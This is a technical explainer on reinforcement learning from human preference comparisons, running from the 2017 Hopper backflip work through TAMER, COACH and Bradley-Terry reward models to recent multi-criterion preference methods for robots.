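# Learning a goal from human judgments instead of a hand-written reward

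## Why a goal can be easier to recognise than to write down

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated body, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Normally a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward, and the agent gets no other description of its task.

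Learning from human judgments replaces the hand-written reward. People watch short samples of the agent's behaviour and say which they prefer, a second network learns to predict their answers, and its predictions serve as the reward. Researchers at two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, showed in 2017 that this works for simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later applied the method to language models. A backflip from the 2017 demonstrations is a good first example because OpenAI also wrote a reward for it by hand.

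The robot is Hopper, a flat simulated figure with one leg. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation for the simulation, lists four body parts (torso, thigh, leg and foot) and three motorised hinges between them. At every step the agent receives an observation, which consists of eleven numbers giving the height of the torso, the angles of the body and how fast everything is moving. It then takes an action by setting three torques between −1 and 1, one per hinge. The agent's rule for choosing an action from an observation is its policy. In the 2017 work the policy was a neural network, and at the start of training it moved the joints at random.

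A policy is good if the rewards it gathers add up to a lot. For a policy $\pi$ the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the policy and the environment, and the agent receives $r_t$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sits just below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the backflip, set it to 0.995 for their robots, so a reward a hundred steps away still counted for about 61% of its face value. Because the agent maximises a sum, it can learn to crouch now, which earns nothing, for the sake of a jump a moment later. It first has to stumble on the jump, though. The learning algorithm has no data on behaviour the agent has never tried, so the policy keeps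 some randomness in its actions. This trying-out of actions with unknown results is exploration.

It is harder to write a reward for a backflip than for hopping forwards, which is Hopper's standard task. A programmer can write the hopping reward in one line, as a fixed bonus at each step for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques.

### The backflip formula

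OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, includes the code of the hand-written reward. Its authors spent two hours on it. In ordinary notation it reads

$$r = \omega \left(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b\right)$$

- $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, in radians per second. It multiplies everything else, so a robot that does not rotate earns nothing, however high it jumps, and one that rotates forwards normally loses reward.
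- $h$ is the height of the torso in metres. Hopper starts with its torso at 1.25 metres. Spinning backwards at 5 radians per second at that height, with the remaining terms at zero, earns 5 × 1.375, or about 6.9 per step. The same spin with the torso at half a metre earns 5.75.
- $p$ multiplies the torque at each hinge by the speed at which that hinge is turning, and adds up the three results. It is positive when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving and negative when they brake. Presumably it is there to encourage a strong push-off.
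- $b$ is the speed at which the robot travels backwards. Its weight is small, and it too looks like a nudge towards how a real backflip moves.

The robot learned to flip using the hand-written formula, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from about 900 human answers, which took less than an hour of one person's time. OpenAI was judging its own work on one pair of animations, and another evening adjusting the coefficients might have narrowed the gap.

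Still, summed over time, $\omega$ measures only how far the torso has turned backwards. No term measures whether the robot lands on its foot, or distinguishes one clean flip from a tumble. The bracket can even go negative if the motors brake the joints hard enough, and then the formula rewards turning forwards. A designer has to anticipate such cases one at a time, whereas someone watching sees a bad landing at once. Researchers at OpenAI could see that their own robot flipped inelegantly, although nothing they had written measured elegance.

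### Who specifies the goal

When human answers replace a reward formula, the designer still chooses the networks, the learning algorithm, the length of the clips (the short recordings that people compare) and the question people are asked. For the standard test tasks, Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and told them to "select the one in which better things happen", but wrote no reward for the agent to learn from.

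The researchers also removed hints about the goal from the simulations. The standard Hopper ends an attempt when the torso tilts too far. An agent can learn from this that tilting matters, even without seeing a reward, so the researchers removed such endings. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

The annotator, the person who compares the clips, doesn't supply a reward either. The annotator only needs to tell a better attempt from a worse one, without having to explain the choice or be skilled at the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, trained agents on people's approval and disapproval, and noted that a person sometimes knows that the agent did well or badly without being able to work out why. That person would find it hard to give advice but easy to show approval or disapproval. Knox and Stone also gave the example of flying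 a helicopter in a simulator, where only an expert can take the controls but many people can tell a good flight from a poor one.

The reward predictor, the network that learns from the comparisons, therefore builds up the goal one answer at a time. It is less clear how much of that goal the annotator had in mind beforehand. Someone who wants a backflip has probably never considered whether a three-quarter turn that ends on the head is better than a tidy jump with no turn, but has to decide when shown the two clips side by side. Knox and Stone also suspected that people raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same behaviour earns less approval later. They called human approval a moving target, but had not tested the idea experimentally. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the joint work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) drew the practical conclusion that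 nobody has to specify the goal in advance, and that a person can correct unwanted behaviour when it appears.

The designers still specified goals to some extent. For the ordinary Hopper task, the contractors' instructions put movement to the right first and used height as the tie-breaker, which states the goal in words instead of a formula. For the backflip, the paper's own authors both chose the goal and did the annotation, so the result shows that a goal can be taught without a formula, but not that an outsider could have taught it.

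### Teaching by demonstration

A more familiar way to teach a task without a formula is to demonstrate it. In imitation learning, the agent gets recordings of someone performing the task and learns to take the same action in the same situation. To demonstrate a task with Hopper, a person would have to set three torques 125 times per simulated second. Christiano and colleagues noted more generally that people have great difficulty demonstrating behaviour on a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

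Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it extracts a reward from them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as finding a reward function given observed, optimal behaviour. For example, it might estimate from recordings of human driving how much weight the driver puts on speed and on staying on the road. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would then find a policy for that reward. Ng and Russell considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If the car or the road changes a little, copying the driver's actions may fail, but the reward still applies.

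Learning from comparisons shares this advantage, since it also produces a reward, but it uses different evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour, which it assumes is the best available. A comparison is between two things the agent itself did, both of which may be bad. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a benefit of using the agent's own behaviour. A robot can only show what its body is capable of, whereas a human teacher may demonstrate something the robot cannot do. The paper was motivated by swarm robotics, where demonstration does not work because the designer cares about what the whole swarm does, cannot steer a single robot as if she were part of the swarm, and usually does not know what each robot should do.

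A demonstration shows a learner an entire run of good behaviour, whereas a plain better-or-worse answer gives it one bit of information. *APRIL* (2012) measured the difference this makes on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient. Inverse reinforcement learning, which received an expert run at the outset, found the best policy on its second round in the cancer problem and after seven rounds on average with the car. The method based on comparisons took about fifteen rounds on each. A demonstration is therefore worth using when somebody can perform the task well, while comparisons are useful for tasks nobody can demonstrate, such as a one-legged robot's backflip.

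### From TAMER to the 2017 system

Knox and Stone first described their TAMER system in *TAMER* (2008). A person watches the agent and presses one key for approval or another for disapproval. The agent fits a model to this feedback and takes whichever action the model scores highest. Unlike a normal reinforcement learning agent, it does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive person considers an action's consequences before pressing a key.

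Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by signalling approval, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The best competing method in Knox and Stone's table was clearing 5 lines by then. Some of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, so the agents trained on human approval learned faster at first but reached a lower peak. At least a quarter of the participants could not program.

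Akrour and colleagues replaced approval with ranking. In their 2011 system, the robot performs a complete run, an expert ranks it against earlier runs, and the robot fits an estimate of the expert's ranking. It then searches for a policy that scores well on the estimate before it performs again. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average. A version without the learned estimate, which showed the expert every candidate policy, needed 140. This is an early measurement of the benefit of a reward predictor, which discards poor candidates without taking up the expert's time. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues added a way of choosing which behaviour to show next and reported competent policies from a couple of dozen rankings. In both studies, however, the expert was a program with a fixed criterion.

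Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced complete runs with pairs of short clips that begin from the same situation. They argued that people find these easier to assess. Their method inferred the desired policy directly from the answers, without first inferring a reward. It learned the target policy on four standard control problems, including balancing a bicycle. Here too, a program gave the answers, by comparing each clip with a policy the researchers had designed in advance.

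Christiano and colleagues described their basic approach as that of Akrour and colleagues, and their way of asking for human judgments as close to that of Wilson and colleagues. Their contribution was mostly to scale up these methods, with the changes that required. The earlier systems dealt with up to four degrees of freedom, or with small sets of discrete situations, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The 2017 system handled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and played Atari games from the screen image alone. It used deep networks for both the policy and the reward predictor. For most tasks, the human judgments came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

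Agents of this size need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, and the people in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of it. Short clips also helped reduce the time people spent on each comparison. The 2017 experiments collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues did, using less than ten times as much human time.

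The 2017 system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward. In the second, the system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to an annotator, who says which clip is better. In the third, the system refits the reward predictor to the comparisons collected so far. No process waits for the others, so the agent is already training on the updated predictor while the annotator looks at the next pair.

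## What the human is asked to judge

An annotator in the 2017 experiments watched two clips of the agent side by side. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks (15 to 60 of the agent's steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds on the Atari games (25 steps). The annotator pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better clip, up for a tie, or down for "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues report that each answer took three to five seconds on average, so the several hundred to several thousand comparisons for one task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

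The system stores each answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$. $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, recorded as the agent's observations and actions, and $\mu$ gives each clip a share of the human's preference, with the shares summing to 1.

| Answer | Stored value of $\mu$ |
|---|---|
| Left clip is better | (1, 0) |
| Right clip is better | (0, 1) |
| Tie | (½, ½) |
| Can't tell | none; the system discards the pair |

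A tie is evidence that two clips deserve about the same total reward, so the reward predictor trains on it. "Can't tell" only means that the annotator could not follow what was happening. In one robot task, the goal was to keep a pendulum upright. Annotators were told to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells", where it had left the screen.

The two clips usually start from different situations. Wilson and colleagues had started both from the same one, but this requires a simulator that can be reset at will. Without that, one clip may show a Hopper in mid-jump and the other a Hopper on its side, and the annotator has to separate what the agent did from where it began. The instructions therefore told annotators to judge only events they could see in the clip. An agent got no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. A clip that began after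 the agent's death counted as average play, while a clip that showed the death was "definitely bad". Annotators for the Atari games also had to play the game for five minutes first, since it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about.

Annotators can judge only what is visible to them. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, which can't be seen in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from the reward they used to measure success.

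### Comparisons against scores

The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than give each one a mark out of ten. They did this mainly because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They based this on experience and did not measure how consistent the annotators were.

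They did measure whether perfect scores would teach the reward predictor better than perfect comparisons. They used synthetic labels, which a program computes from a task's known reward. In one condition the program picked the clip with the higher total reward. In the other it gave the exact total for each clip, and the predictor learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error.

On the robots, comparisons worked much better than exact totals, even though two totals show both which clip is better and by how much. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies a lot. Suppose a clumsy early clip is worth 1 and a skilled later one 100. An error of 10% on the skilled clip adds 100 to the squared error, whereas scoring the clumsy clip as worthless adds only 1. Training therefore mostly corrects errors on the large numbers, and the predictor misses small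 differences between early clips, which the robot needs when it starts learning. Comparisons avoid this problem because they have no scale.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" clipped the rewards in its Atari experiments, so the predictor effectively only had to get the sign right. Comparisons and scores gave clearly different results on individual games, but neither was better overall. A program supplied the scores without error, which favored scoring, and scores from people would presumably do worse.

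### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues also tried single-frame clips on the robot tasks. Performance differed greatly, and they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. In general, longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. One likely reason is that the annotator judges the clip as a whole. An answer about 25 steps doesn't show which steps decided it, and the longer the clip, the harder this is to work out.

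The researchers therefore chose the clip length based on how long annotators took to answer. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, so a shorter clip hardly saved any time. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length where this began, because a shorter clip would lose information and save little time, while a longer one would take more time to judge and each frame would contribute less.

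Clips of a second or two are too short for judging some tasks. In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on real human answers never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to evaluate.

### How much information an answer contains

A choice between two clips contains at most one bit of information, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the probability of the left clip winning is $p$, the answer is worth on average

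$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. When the predictor is already 90% sure of the answer, and rightly so, this comes to 0.47 bits. The option of a tie raises the ceiling slightly, to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits.

A person who takes three to five seconds per answer and never pauses gives 720 to 1,200 answers an hour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the yield at "only a few hundred bits per hour per human", which is consistent with that rate after allowing for breaks and for predictable answers, which carry less information. Its experiments used the same query format, with at most 6,800 comparisons per game. At one bit each, that is 850 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text.

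An answer also doesn't show how much better the winning clip was, or why. A system can learn more from each answer by choosing its pairs well or by changing the question. Researchers have tried several such changes.

### A running signal of approval

In Knox and Stone's TAMER, the agent learns only from the trainer's key presses, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention. The main difficulty is working out which action a key press refers to, since the agent may take many actions before the trainer can react.

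Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, handled this with a weight. Their network $\hat H(s,a)$ predicts the approval $h$ that the trainer would give to action $a$ in situation $s$, and training minimises

$$w\,\left[\hat H(s,a) - h\right]^2$$

where $w$ is the assumed probability that the key press was about that action. They assumed that the delay was equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 4 seconds, so each key press applies to everything the agent did in that window. In the Atari game Bowling this suited the trainers, who tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the throw. A delay distribution from the earlier TAMER work, which put more weight on quick reactions, gave worse results in a small comparison.

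Nine people each trained a Bowling agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and six of the nine people ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. A session produced about 1,000 signals, several times the hourly rate of comparisons, and took only a few thousand steps of play on ordinary hardware. The part of the network that reads the screen had been trained beforehand on images from random play. Warnell and colleagues contrast those few thousand steps with the roughly 10 million simulated steps that the 2017 comparison method needs during its interaction with people.

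The agent learns only while somebody watches, which is impractical for games that take thousands of hours to learn. Warnell and colleagues tested the method only on Bowling, which suits it better than most games because each throw depends on a few decisions and the result is visible within seconds.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, object to collecting feedback through key presses, because finding the right key can distract the trainer and a choice of good, neutral or bad leaves no way to give a rating in between. In their system, the trainer hovers a mouse over a scale to give a graded value at every step, while a second network learns to imitate the trainer's feedback and later takes over giving it. They recruited 50 people, while most earlier studies had fewer than ten, and report success rates up to 30% above ordinary reinforcement learning after 10 minutes of human feedback.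 However, their agents also received the task's own reward, so the human feedback helped them learn an already specified goal faster.

### Approval depends on how well the agent is doing

TAMER and Deep TAMER both assume that the trainer's key presses reflect a fixed function, so the same action in the same situation always deserves the same approval. Knox and Stone suspected early on that this assumption was wrong, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested it.

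The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the worker moved a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). Each worker first heard that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds the dog behaved accordingly, by walking through the green, taking a detour around it, or taking the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers looked at the feedback for the first step of that round, a step that was identical for everyone.

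Workers whose dog had behaved badly gave that step 9.8 on average. Workers whose dog had behaved well gave it −10.8, and those whose dog had taken the detour all along gave it −18.3. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue could explain the earlier finding that trainers give less praise as training goes on, but it doesn't explain why one group praised the same step that another punished.

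MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human approval resembles a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its current policy $\pi$ afterwards. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total expected if it follows its policy from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst one, $V$ is close to 1 and the middle action has an advantage, $Q - V$, of about +1, so it earns praise. Once the agent has learned the best action, $V$ is close to 3 and the middle action's advantage is about −1. The best action's advantage falls to zero as the agent adopts it, which would explain why praise fades. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the idea to deep networks, describes the same pattern,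 in which trainers don't bother to repeat praise for behaviour the agent has already settled into.

If a system learns to predict how much reward a trainer will give for an action, praise that falls short of the prediction can make the action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, with many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. The single reward was less than TAMER had come to predict for staying, so that prediction dropped below the one for driving. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats each signal as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the robot's current behaviour, so any praise makes the action more likely. One of the researchers used COACH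 to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each.

However, COACH can learn poor behaviour even when the feedback follows the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found this problem with that kind of feedback and two others, and proposed a variant that provably converges for all three.

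Comparisons avoid part of this difficulty. If an annotator's standards rise, both clips look worse by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Comparisons don't help when the annotator starts to care about different things, or cares about several things that conflict.

### Freeform Preference Learning

In long tasks, one attempt is often better in some respects and worse in others. For example, a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one recording it grabs the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula properly but drops the toast. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that asking which recording is better overall produces noisy answers, because the answer depends on what the annotator happens to weigh more heavily.

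In one method, annotators compare two recordings separately on each of several criteria, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene, and can name the criteria in their own words. They see complete runs instead of clips, because two clips from a long task may show different stages and be hard to compare.

One network predicts the answers for all criteria. It is built on a model already trained on images and text, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as much the same thing. Given a run $\tau$ and a criterion $l$, it outputs a score

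$$r_\phi(\tau \mid l) = \sum_{t} g_\phi(o_{1:t},\, l)$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is everything the cameras have recorded up to step $t$. Each step can therefore earn credit in the light of what came before it. For a pair of runs $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ that an annotator has compared on $K$ criteria, training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log S\big((2y_k - 1)\,[\,r_\phi(\tau_i \mid l_k) - r_\phi(\tau_j \mid l_k)\,]\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

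Here $y_k$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $\tau_i$ on criterion $l_k$ and 0 if they preferred $\tau_j$, so the factor $2y_k - 1$ sets the sign of the score difference. If the network scores $\tau_i$ two points higher for speed, the term for speed is 0.13 if the annotator agrees and 2.13 if they disagree. This is the Bradley-Terry loss of the 2017 system, except that it has a term for each criterion and drops ties.

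Torne and colleagues keep the scores separate rather than adding them up into one reward. They train the policy to reproduce all the recorded runs, good and bad, with each run's scores written into its instructions, for example "speed: 0.5, smooth: −0.8". After training, they ask for high scores to get good behaviour. They then collect new runs from the improved policy, have annotators compare them, and train again.

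They tested the method on six tasks, the first four with a real robot arm:

- putting a cube into whichever of three coloured bowls the user asks for
- folding a pair of shorts in three folds
- moving toast onto a plate
- laying a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup
- in simulation, putting a piece of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either
- in simulation, quickly placing a nut on the right-hand peg of two, after demonstrations that were fast only for the left-hand peg

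The table gives success rates on the real robot, with 20 trials per entry. The method in the middle column trains the policy in the same way, but the human judges only which run is better overall. The method in the last column imitates the demonstrations and the robot's own successful runs.

| Task | Freeform preferences | One overall question | Imitation plus successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay the table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
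| Plate toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Cube into chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The headline gain of 38 percentage points, from 37% to 75%, comes from these four tasks, not from all six as the abstract states. The cube task inflates the gain because a robot that can't be told which of the three bowls to use succeeds only about a third of the time, however well it handles the cube. Without that task the gain is 33 points, which is still large compared with standard errors of around 10 points on individual results.

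Annotators in the middle column gave about as many answers as those in the first, except on the shorts, where Torne and colleagues found it impractical to match the number and instead spent more annotation time than on their own method. More answers therefore can't explain the result. The simulation results are mixed. On the box task, the policy trained on freeform preferences succeeded 84% of the time and the one trained on the overall question 79%, a difference within the margin of error. On the peg task, both nearly always succeeded, but the freeform policy took 253 steps and the other took 392. The freeform policy was faster than any demonstration it was trained on for that peg, so it had combined the speed of one set of demonstrations with the target of the other.

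Separate criteria also make better use of the annotator's time. For the toast task, 295 pairs of recordings received 1,477 answers, about five per pair, on criteria with 41 different names. The annotator watches each pair once to judge it on all its criteria, and each answer took a little over half as long as an answer to the overall question. Five answers can provide up to five bits of information, but criteria that tend to agree, such as hygiene and quality of plating, would provide less.

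What annotators focus on can change from one round of training to the next. On the shorts, they at first mostly judged whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot folded reliably, they turned to wrinkles and the final alignment. The change was probably in the share of answers that each existing criterion received. Torne and colleagues attribute it to annotators writing their own criteria, but they state in their appendix that they fixed the criteria for the shorts in advance, as they did for the table and the cube. Annotators named their own criteria only in the toast task. The policy still works with a fixed list, and someone has to choose which scores to ask for when using it.

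### Separate objectives for a walking robot

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated four-legged robot, with a language model as the judge instead of a person. The model receives two runs in numerical form and ranks them separately on how closely the robot keeps to the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. It answers each question several times, and the method uses the majority answer.

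To measure accuracy, Chen and colleagues checked the rankings of 100 pairs against a reward that experts had designed.

| How they asked | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, separate answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, repeated | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The first row is not fully comparable with the others because it measures agreement with the whole expert reward, while the others measure agreement with one part of it, which may be easier to judge. The last two rows cover the same questions, and comparing them shows that separate, repeated prompts improve agreement a good deal on speed and somewhat on stability. People might not benefit equally, because a person watching a video has different difficulties from a language model reading columns of numbers.

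On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, robots trained on these rankings matched or beat robots trained on the expert reward. Robots trained with all three objectives scored nearly twice as high as those trained with the best pair, and with speed alone the robot learned almost nothing.

Unlike Torne and colleagues, Chen and colleagues combine the scores into a single reward, as a weighted sum. They set the weights by hand to 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness, and raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles, where stumbling is a greater danger. The exact values made little difference within a reasonable range, as long as speed and stability counted for more than smoothness. The designer therefore makes the trade-off once, whereas a judge who is asked one overall question has to make it again for every pair.

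## Fitting the reward predictor and training the agent on it

The annotator judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The 2017 system bridges this gap with an assumption. Each step has some worth that the annotator never states, a clip is worth the sum of its steps, and the further one clip's sum exceeds the other's, the more likely the annotator is to choose it. If $\hat r(o,a)$ is the reward the predictor gives for taking action $a$ after observation $o$, the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is

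$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)}$$

where the superscripts say which clip a step belongs to. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

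Only the difference between the sums matters. If clip 1 sums to 2.0 and clip 2 to 1.0, the formula gives 0.731. Sums of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same result.

Training adjusts the predictor so that the answers people actually gave become probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big[\,\mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1-p)\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability, from the formula above, that the annotator prefers clip 1, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two clips' shares of the preference. When the annotator picks a winner, one term vanishes and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to that answer. In the example it is 0.313 if the annotator picks clip 1 and 1.313 if the annotator picks clip 2. A tie costs the average of the two, 0.813, and training lowers it by bringing the sums closer together.

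The loss does not specify how to divide a clip's total reward among its steps. The predictor learns this from many clips. Its input is only one observation and action at a time (in the Atari games, the last four frames), so it has to give similar moments similar rewards wherever they occur. If a fall appears in many losing clips that otherwise have little in common, a low reward for falling fits the annotator's choices best. Summing the rewards also assumes that the annotator does not care when in the clip something happens.

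The label $\mu$ can also be a grade between 0 and 1. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such grades in place of all-or-nothing answers and kept the same formula and loss. With a plain win, widening the difference between the sums always lowers the loss, but with a grade of 0.87 the loss is lowest at a difference of 1.9, where the predicted probability is also 0.87. They report higher rewards on simulated robots than with plain answers, and up to 30% fewer human inputs when a second model predicted some of the grades. However, the program that stood in for the annotator computed each grade from the winning clip's reward alone, so the grades did not measure how much better the winner was. For example, a pair of excellent clips of nearly equal worth would get a grade close to 1.

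### Allowing for wrong answers

The Bradley-Terry model already expects annotators to disagree with it on close calls. It also implies that they almost never err when one clip is far better, and real annotators do, because they press the wrong key or look away. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that an answer is random. Half of the random answers favour each clip, so the probability becomes

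$$0.9\,\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + 0.05$$

For sums of 2.0 and 1.0, this lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.708. The allowance has little effect here but a large one when the sums are 10 apart.

| Difference between sums | Annotator chooses | Loss without allowance | Loss with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the higher sum | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| 1 | the lower sum | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| 10 | the higher sum | 0.00005 | 0.051 |
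| 10 | the lower sum | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Without the allowance, one accidental wrong answer in the last row adds as much loss as about 32 correct answers in the first. The allowance reduces the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly an answer changes the predictor, even more than the loss itself. At a difference of 10, the slope for a contrary answer is 1.0 without the allowance and 0.0008 with it. At a difference of 1, it is 0.73 without and 0.61 with, so contrary answers on close calls keep most of their effect.

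This also means that an annotator's correct answer has almost no effect when the predictor is confidently wrong. The correction has to come from other comparisons, on which the predictor is less sure.

### Small datasets and arbitrary scales

People answered 700 comparisons for each standard robot task, few enough for a neural network to memorise easily. A predictor that has memorised them gives meaningless rewards for anything new. Christiano and colleagues took several precautions against this, including using small networks. The predictor for the robot tasks has two layers of 64 units.

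They also train an ensemble of three predictors and use the average of their outputs as the agent's reward. Each predictor learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The predictors should agree where the data determine the reward, and elsewhere they make different errors, some of which cancel in the average.

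For each predictor, the system holds out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, to test the predictor on answers it has not trained on. Training also penalises large weights (L2 regularisation), which favours simpler functions. The system adjusts this penalty during training to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A higher ratio is a sign of memorising, so the system increases the penalty. It reduces the penalty when the ratio is lower, because the predictor then has room to fit the data more closely. On Atari, the predictor also uses dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one unit.

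It is hard to tell how much the ensemble and the penalty contribute. Christiano and colleagues say that both helped in early experiments, and they used synthetic labels to test versions without one or the other. They published the results as learning curves, without figures for the size of either effect, and their discussion concentrates on other variants. The version with a single predictor also chose its comparisons at random, because it had no ensemble disagreement to guide the choice, so that test changed two things at once. The version without the weight penalty kept dropout, so it still had some regularisation.

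Ibarz and colleagues later found that using the ensemble's uncertainty estimates to choose comparisons worked no better than choosing at random and slowed the predictor's updates. They chose comparisons at random instead and used other methods to limit overfitting, including adding random noise to the predictor's input. They also tried sharing weights between the predictor and the policy, and giving the predictor the agent's actions as well as the screen, but neither improved performance significantly.

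Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the predicted reward, because both clips have the same number of steps and adding a constant to every step leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The size of the rewards does affect the predicted probabilities, but it need not match the size that suits the learning algorithm. The 2017 system therefore normalises each predictor before averaging, then shifts and rescales the result to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the robots or 0.05 on Atari.

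The second number let the researchers keep the settings they used with the games' real rewards. One of these settings is a small bonus for keeping the agent's actions random. If all the rewards doubled, the bonus would count for half as much relative to them. Ibarz and colleagues also settled on 0.05 by trial. They describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of the reward, and they renormalise the reward every 100,000 steps.

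### Training on a reward that changes

Any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle train the agent on the predicted reward. But the system refits the predictor all the time, so a movement that received a reward of 0.8 in the morning may receive −0.3 in the afternoon. What the agent has learned about which actions are rewarded then becomes partly out of date.

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which other researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards. These methods adjust the weights $\theta$ of the policy network in the direction

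$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\,\hat A_t\right]$$

where $\hat A_t$ estimates the advantage of action $a_t$ over the agent's usual behaviour. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The agent then discards this experience and gathers more with its new policy. Each update therefore uses recent behaviour with recent rewards, and an old version of the predictor soon stops mattering directly.

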